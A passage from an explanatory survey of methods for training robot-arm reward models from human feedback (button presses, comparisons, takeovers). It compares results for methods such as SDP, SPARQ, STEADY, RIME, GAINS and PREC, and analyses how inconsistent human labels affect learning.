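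The advantage was less clear with labels from real people. Bai and colleagues used existing human preferences for four Robosuite datasets, in which an arm lifts a block or moves a can. STAR averaged 77%, a plain reward model 73% and another method, IPL, 79%. Bai and colleagues also trained simulated walking and running robots to make four unusual movements, using 50 human comparisons for each. One was a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900 comparisons, but Bai and colleagues only showed it on video and did not measure a success rate.

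Both remedies should also work with button presses. The restraint on the policy doesn't depend on where the reward came from. Changing the labels also works in the formula from section 3, where a "good" press with a target of 0.99 pulls a clip's total towards 4.6 and a "bad" press pulls it towards −4.6. However, this draws every good clip towards the same total, whether the arm opened the drawer neatly or barely managed it, a problem that comparisons mostly avoid.

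Neither remedy adds information about what the person wants. If the arm has already spent hours pressing its gripper against the table, those actions count as tried, and their conservative estimate will be high as long as the reward model scores them highly. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024), which combines similar remedies, acknowledges that its preference learning can't accurately separate good from bad actions within a single attempt.

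### Learning from other tasks first

An arm that has to open a drawer may already have data from opening windows and pushing blocks. Hejna and Sadigh use such data to give the reward model a better starting point, so that the person's labels have less left to determine. Their method relies on *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt quickly. If ψ stands for the model's weights and D for the labels of one task, a single step of ordinary training gives

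ψ′ = ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, D)

where L is the loss and α the size of the step. Pre-training searches for the starting weights ψ that make the loss low *after* this step, summed over many earlier tasks. The result may be a poor reward model for any particular task, but a few labels are enough to turn it into a good one.

Every time the person answers more questions, the algorithm returns to the starting weights and adapts them to all the answers so far. Restarting matters because the clips change as the arm improves. A version that continued from its latest weights generally did better than PEBBLE, but not as well as the full method.

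Pre-training used ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 arrangements of each. The researchers then tested six other tasks with a scripted teacher. They allowed 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping a block into a hole. These budgets were a twentieth of PEBBLE's. On every task except the button press, the arm eventually did as well as one trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned little of use from the same number of comparisons.

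The saving is real for the person, but not for the total number of labels. Each of the 250 arrangements came with 6,000 scripted comparisons, or 1.5 million in all. The six test tasks together saved about 93,000, so pre-training used some 16 times as many labels as it saved. This is a good bargain when a simulator supplies the labels for nothing. Someone who had to collect them from people would need a great many new tasks before it paid off. (Hejna and Sadigh suggest a cheaper source for tasks that a robot can already do, which is to assume that its behaviour on the right task is better than its behaviour on any other.)

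Even with a twentieth of the labels, at 10 seconds per comparison, a person would need nearly three hours for the drawer and about seven for the sweeping task. The tests with real labels therefore used easier tasks and smaller budgets, with 64 comparisons for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE failed completely on the window, whereas the pre-trained model led to much better policies. On the door, PEBBLE made some progress, probably because an arm can close a door by slamming into it. Pre-training encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, and the researchers give this task as an example of pre-training hindering a reward model.

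One expert in the method gave all the Meta-World labels, and each method had only two training runs per task. The result shows that a few dozen human labels can be enough when the model starts well, but not how often they would be enough if someone new to robots gave them.

As a side effect, pre-training led the arm to touch objects early, so the expert had more distinct clips to judge. Near the end of the window task, she had to choose between a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's questions at the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

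This approach should suit button presses well, since the loss L can just as easily be the cross-entropy for good-or-bad labels. Hejna and Sadigh note that others had already used meta-learning for classifiers that serve as rewards. The main requirement is that the new task resembles the old ones. If it doesn't, they expect training a reward model from scratch to work better.

### Starting from known failures

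Another source of free labels is bad behaviour. An untrained arm nearly always fails, so a person who watches it spends her first presses saying what everyone already knows. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm assume it. Their method, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), has three steps:

1. The robot makes 50,000 random movements, and the algorithm gives every one of them the lowest possible reward.
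2. The reward model trains on these labels, so it begins by rating aimless movement as bad.
3. The robot practises briefly with this data in its memory, which changes its behaviour. The person's first questions then concern something new.

A person labelling the same movements by hand would have to judge 1,000 clips of 50 steps each. At five seconds per clip, they would spend almost an hour and a half pressing "bad".

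Some random movements are better than others, and a gripper that drifts towards the handle should earn more than the lowest reward. Muslimani and Taylor found that assuming the lowest reward for all random movements caused only a small error, because random behaviour earns close to the minimum. The assumption would be less reliable in a task where random movement often makes progress.

SDP was added to four preference algorithms and tested with each on nine simulated tasks, five of them from Meta-World, using a scripted teacher. It significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. The bad data could also come from a related task. Poor attempts at opening a drawer helped an arm learn to open a door about as much as poor attempts at opening the door itself.

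Muslimani and Taylor also tested numerical ratings of single clips, which are closer to button presses than comparisons are. With SDP, as few as 60 ratings gave performance comparable to training on the true reward. But the robots in those tests walked and ran, and the ratings came from a script and were more detailed than a yes or no. In another study, 16 people, some with no background in computing, gave 40 or 48 comparisons per method for two simple balancing tasks. SDP again did significantly better than PEBBLE in final performance or speed of learning. Neither task used an arm, so the evidence from people and the evidence on manipulation come from different experiments.

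Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on anyone other than their authors.

SDP seems the easiest of these remedies to adapt to button presses, because its artificial labels are in effect "bad" presses on single steps. These labels are also the least informative kind early in training, so the person can leave them to SDP and wait for the first partial successes. But SDP can't supply any examples of "good", and a reward model trained only on random movement and a few successes might reward anything that looks purposeful.

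One alternative, used in a method called SURF, is to let the reward model label extra clips and train on its own confident answers. In Bai and colleagues' tests on three Meta-World tasks, SURF averaged 31% of the score of an arm trained on the true reward, slightly below PEBBLE's 36%. When a model starts from few human labels, some of its confident answers are probably mistakes that more human labels would have corrected.

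### Choosing when to ask

If a person will answer only 100 questions, the algorithm could save them for moments when the robot needs help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) propose a rule for this, called SPARQ, in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The robot asks for help if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again, and it stops asking when it has used all its questions.

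The test of the rule used a simulated UR5, an industrial arm, which had to pick up a cube. A program stood in for the person.

| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of the question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions without reducing success, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the task being so simple that questions help about equally whenever the robot asks them. The robot observes the horizontal position of the cube and chooses a horizontal position for its gripper, so the right policy is little more than copying two numbers. The researchers see SPARQ's steady rate of questions as its advantage, because it might tire a person less than sudden bursts, but the study had no human participants.

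Random choice is hard to beat elsewhere too. Hejna and Sadigh compared random pairs of clips with pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Choosing by disagreement helped with some tasks, especially the drawer task, and made no difference to others. For their human tests on Meta-World, they chose half of the pairs at random so that fewer would be near-identical (section 1).

SPARQ's answers also carried much more information than button presses. When the robot asked for help, the program supplied the correct action and the arm carried it out, so a single answer could save a failing attempt. A "bad" press at that moment would only confirm that the arm was stuck.

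The rule could trigger a request for any kind of label, but it needs a reliable measure of progress. In the cube task, the robot had the true reward and its distance from the cube. An arm that learns only from button presses would have to use its own reward model, which is unreliable when the arm most needs help. While the arm pushes its gripper against the table, its predicted reward keeps rising, so SPARQ would count this as progress and request no label. A safer rule for button presses would also request labels for behaviour that the model rates unusually highly, as Singh and colleagues did with the pictures their model rated most likely to show success.

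## What happens when labels are inconsistent

A person who sees the same clip twice may press "good" the first time and "bad" the second. In the study described below, people did this with about a quarter of the clips. The two labels don't show whether the person's finger slipped or they changed their mind, which need different remedies. Researchers have tested most remedies on scripted teachers that make random mistakes, the easiest kind of inconsistency to handle.

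### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose several labels for the same clip of an arm opening a drawer contradict each other, or contradict what the designer wanted. There are four common reasons:

- *Slips* are accidents. The person meant to press "good" but hit the wrong key, or she looked away.
- *Drift* is a change in one person's standard. A slow pull impressed her in the first hour, but by the third she expects better.
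- *Disagreement* arises because people want different things, such as speed or quiet.
- *Systematic bias* pushes everyone's labels the same way. If the camera angle makes a half-open drawer look fully open, everyone presses "done".

Averaging works well against slips. If each label has a 14% chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent labels is wrong 5% of the time and the majority of five 2% of the time. A reward model gets much the same benefit from single labels on many similar clips. With enough labels, the model gives a total of log(0.86 / 0.14), or about 1.8, to a clip labeled "good" 86% of the time and −1.8 to one labeled "good" 14% of the time. Slips bring the two totals closer together but don't reverse their order.

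More labels don't fix the other three problems. If a person's standard drifts, her average label matches neither her old opinion nor her new one (section 3), and it depends on how many labels she gave under each. If 60% of people want speed, a thousand more labels only confirm the 60%, and the other 40% still get an arm they dislike. If the camera view is misleading, a hundred people can all give the same wrong label, and checking for contradictions won't reveal the error because the labels agree.

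### The same hundred clips, twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how consistently people judge a robot arm. They recorded a humanoid robot's arm making six attempts to reach and press a green button, and three of the attempts succeeded. They then cut the recordings into 100 three-second clips, each showing a single move of 4 to 5 cm.

The researchers recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of them clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same clips played again in the same order, but nobody told the workers. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

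The table shows how often people gave a clip the same label both times. For comparison, the last column gives the rate calculated for someone who picks every answer at random with equal odds.

| Label | Agreement with oneself | Agreement by pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

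Presses look far more consistent than scores if the scores have to match exactly, but the difference disappears if scores can differ by up to two points. The average session was only 34 seconds longer with scores (29 minutes and 56 seconds) than with presses (29 minutes and 22 seconds).

Some of the label changes came from drift in people's standards. Of the 45 people who pressed "good" or "bad", 33 changed their share of "good" presses by more than five percentage points between the two rounds, and 23 of those 33 pressed "good" more often in the second round. Both rounds used the same clips, so better robot performance can't explain the increase. The change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45, and for 27 of the people who gave scores instead.

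The figure of 15 probably understates how many people changed. Yu and colleagues used a test that, for yes-or-no labels, compares how often a person pressed "good" in each round of 100 clips, not which clips they praised. Someone who praised 50 clips in the first round and the other 50 in the second would count as unchanged. For a person who presses "good" half the time, the test would detect a shift in strictness only if it were about 14 percentage points or more, and the correction for testing 45 people raises that threshold.

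The same test showed large differences between people. On average, a person's presses differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the group, and their scores differed significantly from those of 84%. For presses, this means that people differed in how often they pressed "good", but two people with very different standards can still agree on which clips are better.

Comparisons avoid the inconsistency caused by a shifting standard. When a person labels a clip with a button press, she judges it against her own standard (section 6), so the label can change when the standard does. If she compares two clips instead, she judges both at the same moment, and how strict she is doesn't affect which one she prefers. Comparisons don't help if what she values has changed, for example from speed to smoothness.

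### From agreement to an error rate

If each press is wrong with probability e, independently of the others and equally often for good and bad clips, two presses for the same clip agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.763

The solution below one half is e ≈ 0.137, so about 14% of presses would be wrong. This estimate rests on assumptions that the study itself gives reasons to doubt.

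Comparing a person's labels from two passes over the same examples counts drift in her standard as error. If her share of "good" presses rises from 50% to 60%, at least ten of her 100 labels changed because of drift rather than slips, out of an average of about 24 changes. The comparison also misses any mistake she makes both times, such as misjudging the depth of the image in the same way.

Clips also differ in difficulty. If half of them are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, the same overall agreement requires an error rate of about 39% on the other half, or an average of 19% across all clips rather than 14%. Self-agreement also can't distinguish a careful judge from a person who nearly always says yes. A person who ignored the clips and pressed "good" at random 86% of the time would agree with herself 76% of the time, though most participants gave more balanced feedback than that.

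The error rate matters because algorithms often have to assume one. Yu and colleagues cite *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), for the finding that accuracy can significantly affect how efficiently an algorithm learns from yes-or-no feedback. Griffith and colleagues' vote-counting formula from section 2 shows one way this can happen. If the algorithm assumes that presses are right 86% of the time, two net "good" presses make it 97% sure of an action. If the person is actually right 60% of the time, it should be only 69% sure.

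### Sorting scores into good and bad

Yu and colleagues also built a filter for the 0-to-10 scores, called STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics). One person's 6 may be praise and another's a complaint, so the filter works out from each person's own scores which ones count as "good":

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a "good" pile and a "bad" pile.
2. It tries each new score in both piles and puts it wherever the distance between the two distributions ends up larger.
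3. If a score could plausibly belong to either pile, it also moves a borderline score from one pile to the other to separate them.
4. It gives each score a weight. A score far out on its own side counts for more than one that lies towards the other pile.

The output is a weighted yes-or-no label, which an algorithm designed for button-press feedback can use. The researchers trained a separate TAMER model on each person's labels and ran each model ten times on the physical robot. They measured performance with the return from a hand-written reward, which could range from −50 to 14 and included 10 points for pressing the button.

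| Labels used for training | Average return, relative to STEADY |
|---|---|
| Scores filtered by STEADY | 0 |
| Good-or-bad presses | −4.22 |
| Scores above 5 count as "good" | −4.99 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | −5.12 |
| Scores above the person's recent average count as "good" | −6.07 |

If the whole advantage over presses came from pressing the button more often, 4.22 points would mean about four more successes in every ten attempts. The figures don't show how much of the advantage came from more frequent pressing.

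Without the filter, scores did slightly worse than presses, so their extra detail helped only after filtering. The method in the last row uses a moving average to correct for drift. The average adapts when a person becomes stricter, but it also adapts when the robot has a good run. The method then labels some good moves "bad" because the moves around them were better, which may be why it did worst.

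STEADY can't correct inconsistent button presses, because a yes-or-no press has no finer detail to reweigh. Its result supports collecting scores instead. It is also one of the few studies of inconsistent feedback in which ordinary people supplied the labels and a physical arm ran the trained policies, although the task had only five possible moves.

### Scripts that make mistakes

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and an older preference method with each of their five flawed scripts (section 1) on four tasks, including Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-World. PEBBLE generally did better, and its advantage was largest on the manipulation tasks.

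Both methods did fairly well with scripts that skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the scripts that could give a wrong answer. On a four-legged walking task, the scripts that skipped pairs or declared ties even led to better results than the perfect script, which has to pick a winner however small the difference. This suggests giving people an "unsure" button, because a forced guess can teach the reward model something false, while a missing label loses some information.

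These scripts make errors about as often as people do, at least if an error rate for presses carries over to comparisons. Mistake flips 10% of its answers, so if it judged everything twice, its two answers would match 82% of the time. At an error rate of 20%, they would match 68% of the time. Yu and colleagues' participants fall between the two, agreeing with themselves 76% of the time. The kind of error is less realistic, because the script is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one, and its standard never changes.

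Stoc is more lifelike in that it errs mainly on close pairs, but its error rate depends on the scale of the true reward. Meta-World's newer rewards reach about 10 per step, so a 50-step clip can total up to 500. A gap of only five points between two clips brings the error rate below 1%. On a task with small rewards, the script's labels would be close to random much of the time.

Luan and colleagues also tested their method, STAIR, with two unreliable scripts. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The other took each answer from one of two teachers picked at random, a short-sighted one and one that was wrong 20% of the time. RUNE, the third method in the table, rewards exploration where several reward models disagree.

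| Task | Teacher | STAIR | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open, 5,000 comparisons | 10% wrong | 100% | 91% | 63% |
| Door Open, 5,000 comparisons | Mixed | 99% | 89% | 76% |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 comparisons | 10% wrong | 49% | 30% | 12% |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 comparisons | Mixed | 57% | 30% | 11% |

With a perfect teacher, PEBBLE opened the door in 86% of attempts, so the mistakes did no measurable harm there. But in Sweep Into, STAIR's success rate fell from 91% with a perfect teacher to 49% with one that was wrong 10% of the time, even though it had twice as many comparisons as in Door Open. The effect of a given error rate depends heavily on the task, possibly because sweeping a block into a hole needs a more precise reward than opening a door does.

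### Filtering out wrong labels

*RIME* tries to identify and remove wrong answers. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, an answer to which the reward model assigns a very low probability is therefore more likely than others to be a mistake.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose the loss on correct answers is never above ρ = 0.1. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and so gives the wrong answer at most 9.5%. A wrong answer must have a loss of at least −log 0.095, or about 2.35. For small ρ, this is approximately

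threshold = −log ρ + ρ/2

RIME discards answers with a loss above the threshold. In practice no one knows which answers are correct, so RIME calculates ρ from the answers it accepted as correct in the previous update. It also adds an allowance to the threshold, based on how much the losses vary. This allowance starts large and shrinks later, because a clip of new behaviour can produce a high loss even if the person judged it correctly.

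RIME reverses the labels on answers with extremely high losses and returns them to the training data, on the assumption that the person meant the opposite. In the settings that Luan and colleagues list, this happens when the model gave the person's answer a probability below one in 1,000.

A filter like this needs a reasonably accurate reward model from the start, since a bad one will discard good answers and then learn from what is left. RIME therefore prepares the reward model before the first question by training it to predict the bonus that the robot gets for exploring. This also prevents a drop in performance when the robot switches from exploring to learning from answers.

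The paper reports that RIME significantly outperformed earlier methods on Meta-World tasks and simulated walking when the scripted teachers made errors. Luan and colleagues tested RIME only with a perfect teacher, so their experiments with unreliable teachers don't independently check this result. Those experiments do show that a method can tolerate errors without filtering any answers. STAIR changes only which clips the teacher compares, and a robot trained with it still opened the door almost every time when 10% of the answers were wrong.

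The same filter could work on presses, since a "good" press for a clip that the model rates very low also has a high loss. But it only catches occasional slips. If everyone presses "done" for a half-open drawer, the model learns to expect it, and the wrong labels have a low loss. If a person's standard rises, her new labels contradict the model, so the filter may discard them and keep her old ones. It could also remove a rare but correct label. Suppose a person has praised 60 smooth drawer openings and then presses "bad" because the arm knocked over a cup. Until the model has learned to recognise the cup, that press will have the highest loss in the data.

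### Stepping in at different moments

When a person takes over a robot arm, the takeover works like a "bad" press. RLIF, an earlier method, treats every takeover as a sign that the policy has failed. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their takeovers. They collected 100 videos of failed attempts at 52 manipulation tasks and had two operators watch each video five times and mark when they would step in.

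More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 39% differed by about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, and 13% by more than 3.3 seconds. An algorithm can correct for a constant reaction delay by shifting every press back, as COACH does (section 2), but no fixed shift can correct for a delay that varies this much. If the arm makes ten moves a second, a one-second difference assigns the press to a move ten steps away.

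GAINS gives the arm 10 points for success and deducts 1 point for the move just before the operator takes over. It predicts a range of possible returns for each action, not only the average. Suppose a hard push on a box earns 10 points half the time and −1 the other half, depending on whether the operator steps in, while a gentle push always earns 4. The hard push has the higher average, 4.5. But GAINS can average only the lower half of the predicted returns, which gives −1 for the hard push and 4 for the gentle one. During practice, it samples several actions from its policy and picks the one with the highest lower-half average.

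Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. People decided when to step in, but a trained policy supplied the corrections. In the box task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts. The researchers report that it led RLIF by 44% and HIL-SERL, the system from section 4, by 67%. GAINS also led clearly in the rope task. In the two easier tasks, it did about as well as AWAC, which mainly imitates actions that turned out well.

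In two tests on physical arms, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB connector, people decided when to take over and made the corrections. GAINS reached over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the USB connector, where the operator's view was partly blocked. The researchers think late or inaccurate takeovers caused the poor results.

It is less clear that GAINS outperforms its competitors because it handles inconsistent timing. Nobody compared how well it works with consistent operators and with inconsistent ones. In the box task, the success rate fell by 13.4% when the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions, and by 30.7% when they removed the component that gives the rare 10-point successes more influence on learning, which has little to do with operators. In the box and rope tasks, where GAINS had its clearest advantage, the corrections came from a policy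 trained with GAINS, which may have favored it over its competitors. Each result is also an average over only three training runs.

One RLIF side experiment is relevant to training an arm with only a "bad" button. RLIF originally learned only from takeovers, without a reward for success. For about 3,000 steps on the cabinet task, this version kept up with the one that had a success reward, but then it rapidly got worse. The arm had learned to avoid takeovers, which it could do without opening the cabinet.

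### Grouping people who agree

If people want different things, training one arm on everyone's labels can produce behaviour that suits few of them. Training a separate reward model for each person avoids this, but each model then has only one person's labels to learn from. As a compromise, PREC, by Kim and colleagues, sorts people into a few groups by their good-or-bad labels and trains one reward model and one policy per group.

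PREC infers each person's group from her labels. It starts with a reward model for each group, assigns every person to the group whose model best predicts her labels, retrains the models and repeats this eight times. Suppose a person has labelled three clips. One group's model gave her actual labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another's gave them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.09. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, there is an 85% chance that she belongs to the first, so PREC puts her there. Her labels also count towards the other groups' models, but with only 5% of the weight, so that the model for a group with few members doesn't overfit.

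Part of the reward model learns from recordings without labels, by predicting how each action changes the robot's state. Wrong labels can't affect that part, and the labels are needed only to train a small network on top of it.

The tests used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking and running robots, with no real people or robot arms. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency and steady posture, and labelled 50 or 100 clips. The tests measured how well each user's policy matched that user's weights. With error-free labels, dividing users into three or five groups worked better than using one shared model or a separate model for each user, and this mostly remained true when the labels contained errors.

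For those errors, Kim and colleagues adapted Lee and colleagues' five flaws to single labels at two levels. The milder level altered 16% of the labels and the stronger one altered 28%. Some of the altered labels were missing or undecided instead of wrong, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 14% estimated for people. Their version of Stoc is also much noisier than the original. Clip scores here lie between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line, so at the milder level this version labels even a perfect clip "good" only 62% of the time.

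In one of the four environments, the researchers also varied the number of labels. With 10 to 50 labels per user, grouping gave clearly higher average satisfaction than either separate models or a single shared model. With 500 per user, separate models had the highest average. For the least satisfied users, the shared model did surprisingly well when labels were scarce, but got much worse as the number rose from 100 to 500. The extra labels described people's conflicting wishes more accurately, but one reward still couldn't satisfy them all.

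The simulated users all had the same standard for "good" and differed only in what they valued. Yu and colleagues' participants, however, pressed "good" at very different rates, even though the task was simple and everyone had the same goal. With real presses, PREC might therefore group people by strictness and train separate policies for people who want the same behaviour. A designer could guard against this by estimating a threshold b for each person along with the reward, so that the chance of a "good" press becomes σ(R̂ − b). This adds only one parameter per person, and strict and lenient people could then share a reward model.
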